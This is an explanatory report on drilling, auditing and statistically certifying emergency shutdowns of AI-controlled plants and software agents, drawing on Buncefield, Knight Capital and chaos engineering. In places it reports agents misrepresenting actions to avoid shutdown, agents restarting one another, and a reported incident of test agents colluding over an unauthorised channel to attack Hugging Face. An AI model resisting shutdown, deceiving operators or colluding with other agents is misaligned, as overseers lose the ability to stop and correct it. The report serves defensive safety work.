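# Testing and Certifying Emergency Shutdown of AI-Controlled Systems

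## What has to work when an AI-controlled system is stopped in an emergency?

An emergency shutdown is the procedure that ends an AI system's control of a process and brings that process to a safe state. The process may be a chemical plant, a fleet of vehicles, a trading desk, or the work of software agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks on other computer systems with little supervision. A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm, either at a standstill or operating under other control. The fallback is whatever takes over when the AI stops, which can be a simpler controller, an earlier version of the software, a human operator, or a standstill. A demand is any occasion, real or simulated, that calls for the fallback. Real demands are rare, so anyone who wants to know whether the fallback works has to look for evidence.

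In public debate, an emergency shutdown mechanism for AI is mostly called a "kill switch". On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that sets up an expert panel to study one for advanced AI (The Indian Express, 2026). The term comes from the factory floor, where it fits well enough because the machine and its red button are in one place and most machines are harmless once the power is off. But a large AI service runs in many data centres, with backup systems that keep it running through an outage, and whatever it controls may be dangerous when the control stops.

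Suppose an AI at a pumping station reads a level gauge and sets the speed of the pumps that fill a storage tank. An independent high-level cut-off near the top of the tank, a switch wired straight into the pumps' power supply, should stop the pumps when the liquid reaches it, whatever the AI's output. A conventional backup controller can run the pumps by fixed rules, starting them below one level and stopping them above another. An operator can also take manual control at a panel. If a dangerous deviation began, such as the gauge freezing while the pumps run at full speed, the tank would overflow 12 minutes later. This interval between the start of the deviation and the damage is called the time to harm, and the whole shutdown must finish within it.

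### From the deviation to the restart

A person or an instrument has to detect the deviation, which is harder when a gauge freezes because every alarm that depends on it stays silent. This happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes by the British regulators for major industrial hazards, the gauge on Tank 912 stopped registering at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. None of the three alarms that used the gauge could sound, and the control room staff were used to relying on alarms. The problem went undetected for 152 minutes, more than twelve times as long as the pumping station has, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from the vents in the tank roof.

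Staff can also receive warning signals and not act on them. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, caused its automated order router to send millions of unintended orders. The router contained no AI, but the shutdown problem is the same. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and an error before the market opened. Nobody had designed those e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. For software agents, the detector is often another program. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, meaning that the agent doesn't wait for each action to be reviewed. The monitor can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns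 that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

The next step is the decision to stop. Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, lagged on busy days and could not block orders, and the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. The router therefore stayed connected for about 45 minutes while technology staff looked for the cause. One remedy is to make stopping the default. For its most severe monitoring alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to an opinion piece in Gulf News. That may suit an AI laboratory, but at the pumping station the pause would come at least 18 minutes too late. A high-level cut-off is valuable largely because it does not depend on a decision.

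Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company from public documents and looked for the person or body responsible for each control action. They found no one named as having the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system's work. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment but no one who could narrow it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may well have such people and not disclose them.

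A stop command has to reach the equipment. Buncefield's control screen had a red emergency "stop" button meant to close all the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and a number of the supervisors did not know that. For two of the three pipelines into the site, the working ways to force a shutdown were a telephone call to another terminal, a high-level switch, or a manual call point on the neighbouring company's site.

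An emergency stop has to end the AI's control of the system, either by instructing the AI to halt or by cutting its power, network access or permissions. An instruction may not work if the fault lies in how the AI handles instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, also warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Enforced stops don't need the AI to obey, but they can fail too. The same guidance describes systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and rely on the stored answer from then on. The agencies treat this as an opening for attackers, but it would also let an agent keep a permission that an operator had revoked in an emergency. Ending the agent's own process may not be enough either. Turner's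 *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that interim advice issued by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 calls for controls that also restrict network access and break the link between the agents and the infrastructure running their model.

After the AI is cut off, the fallback has to take over the process in whatever condition the AI left it. If the pumping station's backup controller reads the same frozen gauge, it will follow its fixed rules and keep filling the tank.

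It is easy to skip confirming that a process has stopped, because a stopped process and a stuck level gauge can look the same on a screen, with the displayed level not rising. The operator therefore needs a second source, such as a flow meter or a look at the tank. Supervisors at Buncefield had no independent display of whether two of the pipelines were running, or how fast.

The restart comes last. It falls outside the time to harm but can begin a new one. If operators restart the pumping AI while the gauge is still frozen, the emergency repeats with less room left in the tank. For agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping earlier versions so that operators can return to one known to behave well. Gulf News adds that a business should decide in advance who may approve the restart, and should check unfinished transactions before restarting.

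The durations of these steps add up. Suppose the operator at the pumping station gets an alarm after four minutes, takes five to confirm that it is real, and needs three to reach the panel and stop the pumps. Every step has worked, but in those 12 minutes the tank has filled to the brim. Carlucci and colleagues' definition of losing control includes cases where people can still halt or reverse an AI's changes, but too late to prevent serious harm. The time to harm can also change. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The same proportional rise at the pumping station would cut the 12 minutes to a little over seven.

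### Stopping the AI and reaching a safe state

In a chemical plant, a heat-releasing reaction keeps producing heat after the controller stops. If the AI also ran the cooling, switching off the AI makes overheating more likely. To reach a safe state, the plant has to close the feeds and keep coolant moving until the vessel is cold, so some equipment must run after the AI is switched off.

A driverless car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second. If the power to its driving computer is cut, the car keeps moving with nothing steering it. Another system, with enough sensing of its own, has to brake the car and bring it somewhere safe to stop, such as a hard shoulder and not a railway crossing.

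Stopping Knight's router kept the firm's trading positions from growing, but people still had to close them. By the time the orders stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. The value of these positions moved with the market whether or not any program was running, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million.

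Software agents leave the most to clean up when they are stopped. Gulf News gives the hypothetical case of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether it is pending or complete and whether it can still be stopped. Similarly, halting changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made. Agents can also start secondary tasks and further agents, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that operators cannot always see these. Shutting down only the listed agent may leave these running, so the operator needs a record of what each agent has started and which systems it can reach.

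Some processes cannot be stopped safely. On a power grid, generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, and switching everything off causes the blackout that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. In both cases, the safe state is continued operation under other control, and the fallback must do the job well from the first second. The agencies' advice that agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a human suits invoices and customer tickets, but it suits an AI that balances a grid only if something else can already balance it.

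### Hidden failure

People notice faults in equipment that is used every day. If a pump at the station breaks, for example, the level drops. The high-level cut-off does nothing on an ordinary day, whether or not it works. A fault in a standby system that is visible only when someone tests or needs the system is called a hidden failure. Hidden failures are the reason for testing standby equipment.

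At the Buncefield fuel depot, Tank 912 had an independent high-level switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines and sounded an alarm. To test it, technicians raised a lever, which set off the alarm circuit just as rising petrol would. Afterwards the lever had to return to the horizontal, where a padlock held it, because the switch did not work with the lever in the lower position. The installers thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and did not fit it, so after periodic tests the lever stayed in the disabling position or was free to fall into it. The switch could therefore pass a test that left the tank unprotected. Another busy petrol tank on the site had run for at least nine months with no such switch. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes in its account of Buncefield that maintenance tests showed the switch to be working while operating staff said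 otherwise.

Over 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people on a Sunday morning when the neighbouring industrial estate was fairly quiet.

### What each kind of check examines

Five kinds of check are relevant to hidden failures. A proof test is a periodic test of standby equipment meant to reveal them. For example, a technician raises the cut-off's float and sees whether the pumps lose power. A drill is a planned exercise in which people and equipment carry out all or part of a shutdown under simulated emergency conditions. A redundancy check examines whether the backups are present and working, and whether one fault could disable several of them. An audit compares records, equipment and practice with stated criteria. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a defined item met a defined standard when the body assessed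 it.

| Link in the chain | At the pumping station | Checks that examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the deviation | The gauge or the cut-off registers the rising level | Proof test; redundancy check for shared sensors |
| Decide to stop | The operator accepts that the alarm is real | Drill; audit of who holds the authority |
| Send the command | The stop signal reaches the pumps | Proof test of the whole circuit; drill |
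| Cut the AI's control | The pumps no longer respond to the AI | Proof test; drill |
| Bring in the fallback | The backup controller or the operator runs the pumps | Drill; redundancy check |
| Confirm the stop | A second instrument shows no inflow | Drill; redundancy check |
| Restart | Staff find the cause and reset the cut-off | Drill; audit of the restart records |

The table has no row for certification because a certificate can apply to any of the rows. A certificate for the cut-off switch covers the switch as the assessor saw it, not a padlock left off the following year. What an audit covers likewise depends on what the auditor chooses to examine. The COMAH Competent Authority found that independent auditors at Buncefield checked whether a system was in place, but not whether staff used it or whether it worked.

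## How is a shutdown drill designed and scored?

The red "stop" button on Buncefield's control screen would have failed a simple drill in which one person presses the button and another watches a valve. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the contractor that maintained the system never tested the button. A drill can reveal a fault like this before an emergency, but only in the parts of the shutdown that people carry out during the drill.

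### Four levels of realism

The least realistic drill is a tabletop discussion, in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through a scenario. In a simulation, they operate a copy of the controls connected to a computer model of the process. A partial test uses some of the live equipment. In a full live shutdown, staff end the AI's control of a running process and the fallback takes over.

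| Kind of drill | At the pumping station | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Operators and managers talk through a frozen gauge | All the equipment, and how long each step takes |
| Simulation | An operator works a copy of the panel while a model fills a virtual tank | The real wiring, pumps and permissions |
| Partial test | A technician trips the high-level cut-off and the pumps stop | Every link outside the test, and the handovers between links |
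| Full live shutdown | The operator cuts off the AI with the pumps running, and the backup controller takes over | Every other scenario, and the conditions of a real emergency |

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which the American research organisation RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems around the world.

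In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the systems at risk but doubted that the United States could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Their discussions implied that the government would need to know what was deployed in the country and have arrangements with the companies that owned it. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case the attack had compromised the software. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably also have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to organise the response.

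These findings concern the decision to stop and the sending of the command, and they took eight hours of play. Nobody pressed a switch or timed anything, and RAND designed the exercise to collect open questions and missing plans, with no pass mark. The players' doubts are also only as reliable as their knowledge of the equipment, and nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. A tabletop exercise can show that a plan is missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise, a simulated loss of control at an AI laboratory in April 2025, after which one participant said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. More realistic drills are needed to test whether an existing plan would work.

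A simulation adds controls and time pressure, but the copy may differ from the original. A simulator built from Buncefield's screens could easily have closed its virtual valves when a trainee pressed the red button, because that is what the button was meant to do. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's account of its disaster drills, notes that sandboxes (isolated copies of a computer system used for testing) can have significantly different settings from the live system.

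Partial tests use real equipment but miss faults outside the tested part. Buncefield's test lever set off the alarm circuit without the tank's floating lid having to lift anything, so a successful test gave no information about the lid. Several partial tests can cover a whole chain if they overlap. If one test at the pumping station ends when the alarm sounds at the panel and the next begins with the signal leaving the panel, both can miss a broken contact in the stop button. Operators who can't safely stop a process, such as a power grid, have to rely on overlapping partial tests.

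A full live shutdown is the only test in which each link in the shutdown chain has to work with the actual output of the link before it. Even then, the drill covers one scenario on one day, with people nearby who know it is a drill.

### Designing a drill for the pumping station

A drill needs a claim specific enough to be proved false. For the pumping station, one such claim is that if the level gauge freezes with the pumps at full speed, the operator on shift and the backup controller will stop the inflow within 12 minutes of the freeze. This claim includes the fault, the people and equipment, the result and the deadline.

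Software engineers go further and write such claims so that a program can check them. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes ChaosEater, a system in which AI agents plan and run failure tests on other software. The agents define each condition that should hold as a measured value with a threshold, and turn it into a short script. The claim under test is that all the scripts still pass while the fault is present. At the pumping station, the measured value could be the flow meter reading on the inlet pipe, with a threshold of zero, so that nobody has to judge afterwards whether the pumps had slowed enough to count as stopped.

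The next choice is which faults to rehearse. ChaosEater picks from the faults that its injection tool can produce, which is convenient, but these may not match what can go wrong at a particular site. A hazard analysis gives a more relevant list because it starts from the harm and works back to the causes. For example, the tank overflows if the inflow continues for too long. That could happen because the gauge freezes or reads too low, the AI raises the pump speed for no good reason, or an electrical contact sticks and the pumps stop responding to commands. Each cause, and each plausible pair of causes, is a candidate scenario.

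*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how companies run such tests, recommends drawing on past events and involving everyone who knows the system. Buncefield shows why both matter. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005 and the accident on 11 December. The supervisors knew that it stuck, and sometimes freed it themselves, but the faults were not in the electronic defects log and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. A drill based on the log alone would have left out the fault that started the accident.

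The designer also has to decide whether to warn the staff. An announced drill is a fair test of the equipment and the written procedure, but operators who expect an alarm will notice it sooner and doubt it less. An unannounced drill measures detection and decision times more realistically, but it is riskier because an operator who thinks the emergency is real may do something drastic, such as cutting power to the whole station. It makes sense to hold an announced drill first and an unannounced one once the equipment has passed.

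To inject the fault, a technician holds the gauge's signal at its current value. The AI, the screen and every alarm that depends on the gauge then receive a constant reading, as happened at Buncefield. Starting with a nearly full tank would create a real emergency, so the drill should begin with the tank almost empty. The tank would then take, say, 40 minutes to overflow, while the staff work against the 12 minutes on the clock. The scenario assumes that the high-level cut-off has failed, but the real cut-off stays in service, and an observer at the tank reads the level from a second instrument.

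The staff need abort rules before anyone injects the fault. At the pumping station, the drill could end at once if the observer's reading passes an agreed level, if the observer loses contact with the control room, or if an unrelated alarm sounds. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) similarly says that testers of AI agents should stop when the activity could affect real systems or people outside the test, when it exceeds agreed limits, or when they can no longer monitor it adequately. The way to abort must not depend on the link under test. If the drill tests whether the panel can stop the pumps, the person who calls it off should stand at the pumps' circuit breaker. An aborted drill does not count as a pass.

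Precautions reduce the risk that a drill will cause the accident it rehearses, but do not remove it. At Google, technical staff from several departments review every test, and every test needs a plan for reversing it. A command centre monitors all the tests and steps in when one goes wrong. Even so, the drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. To avoid some of this damage without losing information, Google lets a service skip a test that its owners already know it would fail, but counts it as having failed. Owners who claim that their service would pass must still run the test. Similarly, if the staff at the pumping station already know that the backup controller reads the frozen gauge, they should record a failure and fit a second gauge rather than fill a real tank to prove it.

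### The time budget

If they have fitted one and the pumps keep their last speed when the AI's commands stop, the tank continues to fill until the backup controller takes over and stops the pumps. The station allows two minutes to detect the fault, five to decide to stop, one to cut off the AI and two to start the backup. The inflow then ends after ten minutes, which leaves a margin of two minutes.

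| Link | Budget (minutes) | Drill with a slow decision | Drill with slow detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Decide to stop | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cut off the AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start the backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Margin against 12 minutes | 2 | −1 | −1 |

In the first failed drill, the operator spends three extra minutes trying to reach a manager by telephone. The other three links meet their targets exactly, but in a real emergency the tank would have been overflowing for a minute by the time the pumps stopped. A score of 75 per cent would be misleading, because the links run one after another, and meeting the targets for three of them can't make up for an overrun in the fourth that exceeds the margin.

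The result of the second failed drill depends on when the clock starts. It has to start when the technician freezes the signal. If the observers started it when the operator noticed the fault, they would record eight minutes for a shutdown that took 13. The clock has to stop only when the equipment has moved, because a command has no effect until then. The COMAH Competent Authority thought that the valves at Buncefield might have taken several minutes to close even if the stop button had worked.

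An 11-minute run is harder to score because it meets the deadline but uses up half the margin. A reasonable rule is to fail any run over 12 minutes and to pass a run between 10 and 12 only if the staff find out which link was slow and why. Any link that exceeds its target deserves the same inquiry, even when the total looks good, because luck elsewhere may have made up the lost time. For example, an operator may have caught a frozen gauge quickly only because they happened to be looking at the flow meter.

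The two-minute margin allows for error in the 12-minute estimate and gives the operator time for a second attempt. It would not cover an inflow that rose as sharply as it did at Buncefield. That would leave a little over seven minutes, so a shutdown that took its full ten-minute budget would be more than two and a half minutes late. The designer should therefore work out the time to harm at the highest flow the pipe can carry. If the flow meter shows that water is still coming in after ten minutes, the operator has two minutes left, which is enough to open a circuit breaker beside the panel but not to repeat the cut-off and the backup start, which together take three.

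### Deliberate failures in live services

Large internet companies have more experience than most in deliberately causing failures in live systems. Google's programme is called DiRT, for Disaster Recovery Testing. *Google DiRT*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book on the subject, dates the programme to 2006 and traces it to role-playing exercises much like tabletop ones. Later drills used live equipment, and today DiRT also covers departments such as finance and personnel. Google has taken down data-centre clusters and offices without notice, and it keeps key experts and managers out of drills to see whether their colleagues can cope without them.

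In one drill, the organisers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data centre that housed internal systems. They also disconnected the headquarters because it was so close to the imaginary earthquake. Some teams had tried to keep services going by moving them to their own workstations, and this disconnection defeated those attempts. The outage also disrupted the systems that check passwords, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but the tool for redirecting them depended on a system that was down. A system for approving internal business requests switched to its backup as planned, but no requests could be approved because all the approvers were in Mountain View, as were the only people who could appoint others.

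Tests of single services would have missed most of this. An AI shutdown can have the same kind of weakness. If the operator has to log in to the stop panel through a service that the emergency has disabled, the operator can't use the panel, even if it passed every test in which that service was running.

Another of Google's drills shows why a score should record how a result came about. A data centre had to run on its generators for a long period and buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvals from headquarters. The staff did not know where to find the written procedure for emergency spending, so they found an employee who was willing to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. Judged by the outcome alone, the fallback worked, but it depended on that employee being at work that day.

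Netflix tested more continuously, using a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers while customers are using the service. Netflix (2011) explained that it ran the program in the middle of the business day with engineers standing by, so that the same failure at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would go unnoticed. A second program, Chaos Gorilla, simulated the loss of a whole Amazon availability zone, a group of data centres that should fail independently of other groups. A third, Latency Monkey, delayed a service's replies for so long that other services treated it as dead, although it was still running. Netflix said that much of this collection was still an aspiration at the time. *Chaos Engineering*, an InfoQ article by Netflix engineers, describes later exercises called Chaos Kong, which simulated the loss of an entire region. The engineers gave the name chaos engineering to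 experimenting on a large computer system to build confidence in it.

The evidence for live experiments comes largely from the companies that run them. *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that staff resolved most scenarios in one recent drill "painlessly", but gives no number. The review of company practice found surprisingly few sources on experiments in live systems, although running them is one of the field's founding principles.

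A shutdown drill can borrow the methods of chaos engineering, but it has to reverse the pass criterion for the AI itself. Chaos Monkey succeeds when the service keeps running. Netflix used it to build automatic recovery, so that when a server fails, others take over its work. This recovery is dangerous in an emergency shutdown because the infrastructure may treat an operator's stop as a breakdown and restart the AI on another machine a few seconds later. To pass the drill, the AI should stay off while the fallback keeps running.

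### Stand-down drills for software agents

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill" for software agents. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has no access to any system and is no longer doing anything. This is stricter than the article's opening call for agents that "obey an order to stop", because an agent could obey and still hold working passwords. An agent could also ignore the order but be harmless because someone has revoked its passwords. A drill should therefore record separately whether the agent stopped when told to and whether the enforced stop worked without its cooperation.

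The article also calls for the drill to cover agents working as a team. It cites a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says that they were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident shows less about products on sale, but it still supports the point that tests of single agents can miss what a group does.

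Agents that stop correctly in separate drills can fail to stop when they work together. Suppose agent A, which updates customer records, has handed half the work to agent B, scheduled a clean-up job for midnight and started a separate program that copies files. Agent B has an instruction to restart A if A is silent for ten minutes. If an operator stops only A at 3:00 p.m., the copying continues, B restarts A at 3:10, and the clean-up job runs at midnight.

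Lu, who works at the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes addressing this problem with a procedure she calls coordinated shutdown. The system records all the work that each agent starts or delegates in a log that the agents can't alter. When a stop is necessary, a shutdown controller uses the log to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw permissions. It must first remove anything that would start when the agent stops responding, so it would delete B's restart instruction before stopping A. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. At the pumping station, this would mean starting the backup controller before cutting off the AI, so that the pumps would not run uncontrolled for two minutes.

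An independent verifier then checks for processes that are still running, tasks still in a queue and permissions that still work. In the example, the first check would find the copying program and the second would find the midnight job. Reading the list of permissions is not enough for the third check, because a system may still be relying on an answer it stored before the shutdown. It would be safer for the verifier to try the agent's old password on a harmless test record and see whether the system refuses it. The drill fails if even one process, task or permission remains.

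Neither the agents nor the shutdown software should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. The verifier can be much simpler than the agents it checks, since it can determine whether a program is running without understanding the program's task. In a real emergency, the verifier should run its checks after the shutdown to avoid delaying it.

Lu designed these patterns for testing AI systems before release and reports no experimental results for them. They seem just as useful for agents already in use, but they depend heavily on the record of delegated work. If the record is incomplete, operators may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones. A clean result also applies only to the conditions the verifier checked.

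A stand-down drill needs a deadline, as the pumping station drill does. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, imagines a military logistics system whose screen confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments until nobody can safely cancel them. It argues that people must be able to stop an AI within the time that the task allows. That time is much harder to calculate for an agent than for a tank. According to the same piece, Britain's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detection. Nobody found any resulting harm outside the test, but a response that took an hour would have been too late at Knight Capital, whose router did its damage in 45 minutes.

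### Restoration, repair and retest

Treating the last steps of a drill as tidying up can leave a safety device disabled, as the high-level switch on Buncefield's Tank 912 shows. The installers had left off the padlock that held its test lever in place, so the lever could drop after a test into the lowered position, which disabled the switch. That position had no use on this tank. It existed only because the manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, where lowering the lever was the test.

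The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in 2006, warned other sites to check their switches for the same fault. More frequent tests would not have helped, because each test lifts the lever out of the disabling position, produces a correct alarm and lets the lever fall back. The switch passes, but the tank is unprotected until the next test.

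Restoration is therefore part of the test, and nobody should record a pass until someone has confirmed that the equipment is back in its working state. For this switch, someone has to look at the lever and the padlock, because pulling the lever again would disturb the state being checked. The Health and Safety Executive told operators who could not confirm that their switches worked to consider temporary measures, such as close supervision and measuring the level by hand.

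*CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) lists the missing step, replacing the padlock after testing, as a safety requirement for the maintenance technicians. Stating the step is better than leaving it unstated, but it still relies on every technician remembering it. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from moving below the horizontal, which protects the tank even when someone forgets the padlock.

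The drill at the pumping station carries a similar risk. If the technician forgets to release the gauge's signal afterwards, the gauge stays frozen and could cause the accident the drill was meant to prevent. Before handing control back to the AI, the staff should run the pumps briefly and check that the reading rises on both gauges. For software agents, the staff should restore only the permissions each agent had before the drill and delete any the testers created. Lu adds that people should review the saved instructions and shared memory that a restarted agent will use.

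The recorded times then help the station choose repairs. In the drill with the slow decision, the station could try to make the operator decide faster. It could also start the backup controller while the operator is still deciding. If switching to the backup then takes no noticeable time, the total falls from 13 minutes to 11, even though the decision still takes eight. But the change may create new faults, such as two controllers sending commands to the same pumps, so the station has to repeat the whole drill, not just the part it repaired.

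A retest can uncover another fault, as it did when Google drilled its emergency communications plan. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the conference line could hold only 40.

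## How much does a run of passed tests prove?

Suppose the pumping station repairs every fault its drills reveal and then passes 12 monthly drills in a row. This record makes a terrible fallback unlikely, but it doesn't show that the station's fallback is good. A fallback that fails on one demand in ten would still have a 28 per cent chance of passing all 12 drills.

A fallback's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed. How low a PFD the test record supports depends on the number of tests, which faults they could have revealed, and what else the operator knows about the equipment.

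### The zero-failure bound

If the PFD is p, the fallback passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising an unbroken run becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have produced the run less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest value that remains:

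p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 passes in 12 drills, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 22 per cent. A single failure among the 12 would raise it to 34 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the PFD is below 1 per cent takes 299 passes without a failure, or 25 years of monthly drills, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 passes, or 250 years. For long runs of n passes without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n.

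Statisticians say that the 12 passes show a PFD below 22 per cent "at 95 per cent confidence". They mean that a fallback with a higher PFD would fail at least one of 12 drills at least 95 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the PFD is below 22 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If every PFD is treated as equally likely at the start, the chance of passing the next drill after n passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after 12 passes the chance of failing the next drill is about 7 per cent. That figure is a best guess for someone with no other information, while the 22 per cent is a limit on how bad the fallback could plausibly be.

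The bound assumes that the tests are independent, that the system does not change, and that test conditions match those of real demands. If a technician presses the stop button 12 times in one afternoon, the later presses add little evidence to the first. In the extreme case, all 12 count as one test and the bound rises to 95 per cent. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

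The test conditions matter just as much. Suppose a third of real emergencies happen at night, when one operator is on duty, and the station holds all its drills by day. A thousand daytime passes would not show whether shutdown works at night, so the PFD over all emergencies could still be about a third.

### Equipment that breaks between tests

The zero-failure bound applies when the chance of failure is the same on every demand, whenever it comes. That condition does not hold for the high-level cut-off, because its float can seize or its contacts can corrode between tests. For such equipment, engineers use a rate of hidden failures, λ, and average the chance of failure over the time between tests.

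If a cut-off works at the end of a test, the chance that it has failed t years later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the number is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the interval between tests. A demand can come at any point in the interval, so the average is half the peak:

average PFD ≈ λT/2

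This is the simplest of the calculations that engineers make under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics or software, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants. With 0.02 hidden failures a year and one test a year, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01, but it reaches 0.02 by the day before the test.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also interpret the average as a share of time. A PFD of 0.01 corresponds to about 88 hours a year without protection, averaged over many years. A real cut-off works throughout 49 years out of 50, and in the other year it is out of action for an average of six months before the test reveals the fault.

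The float switch, the relay and the pumps' power switch must all work for the shutdown to succeed, so its PFD is about the sum of theirs, at least when those PFDs are small and the parts fail independently. Three parts with a PFD of 0.01 each give a total of about 0.03.

IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels by the PFD they must achieve. The bands below apply to functions with at most one demand a year. The last two columns show how many consecutive passes it would take to support the weakest claim in each band by testing alone.

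| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Passes needed at 95% confidence | At one test a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 25 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 250 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 2,500 years |

The cut-off, at 0.01, is on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Yet if it had passed 12 annual tests, the zero-failure bound would allow a 22 per cent chance of failing the next one. The results differ so much because the formula takes the failure rate of 0.02 a year as given. Twelve years without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 0.25 a year, so the station's own tests can hardly check the 0.02 figure.

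The failure rate has to come from a larger population of similar equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component with two hidden failures per million hours. With yearly testing, it will pass about 56 tests on average before it fails one. A site with 25 such components can expect a failed test about every second year, which is often enough to notice if the assumed rate is badly wrong. A newly written program for stopping software agents has no such population, so entering a failure rate for it into the formula would give a precise-looking result based on little evidence.

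### Failures that the test cannot reveal

The formula also assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that this means the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and repairs make the equipment as good as new. They say these assumptions are not realistic, but are sometimes realistic enough.

Test coverage is the share of possible dangerous hidden failures that a given test would reveal. Suppose the annual test of the cut-off has 70 per cent coverage and the station replaces the device after ten years. The test finds 70 per cent of the failures within a year, but the other 30 per cent can stay hidden for the whole ten years. The average PFD is therefore:

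0.7 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.007 + 0.03 = 0.037

This is almost four times the figure for a perfect test, and over 80 per cent of it comes from failures that the annual test never finds. Testing twice as often would reduce the PFD only to 0.0335. Replacing the cut-off after five years would reduce it to 0.022, and raising the coverage to 90 per cent would reduce it to 0.019. The PFD also rises over the ten years, which the ten-year average does not show. It averages 0.01 in the first year and 0.064 in the tenth, even though the cut-off may pass every test in that time.

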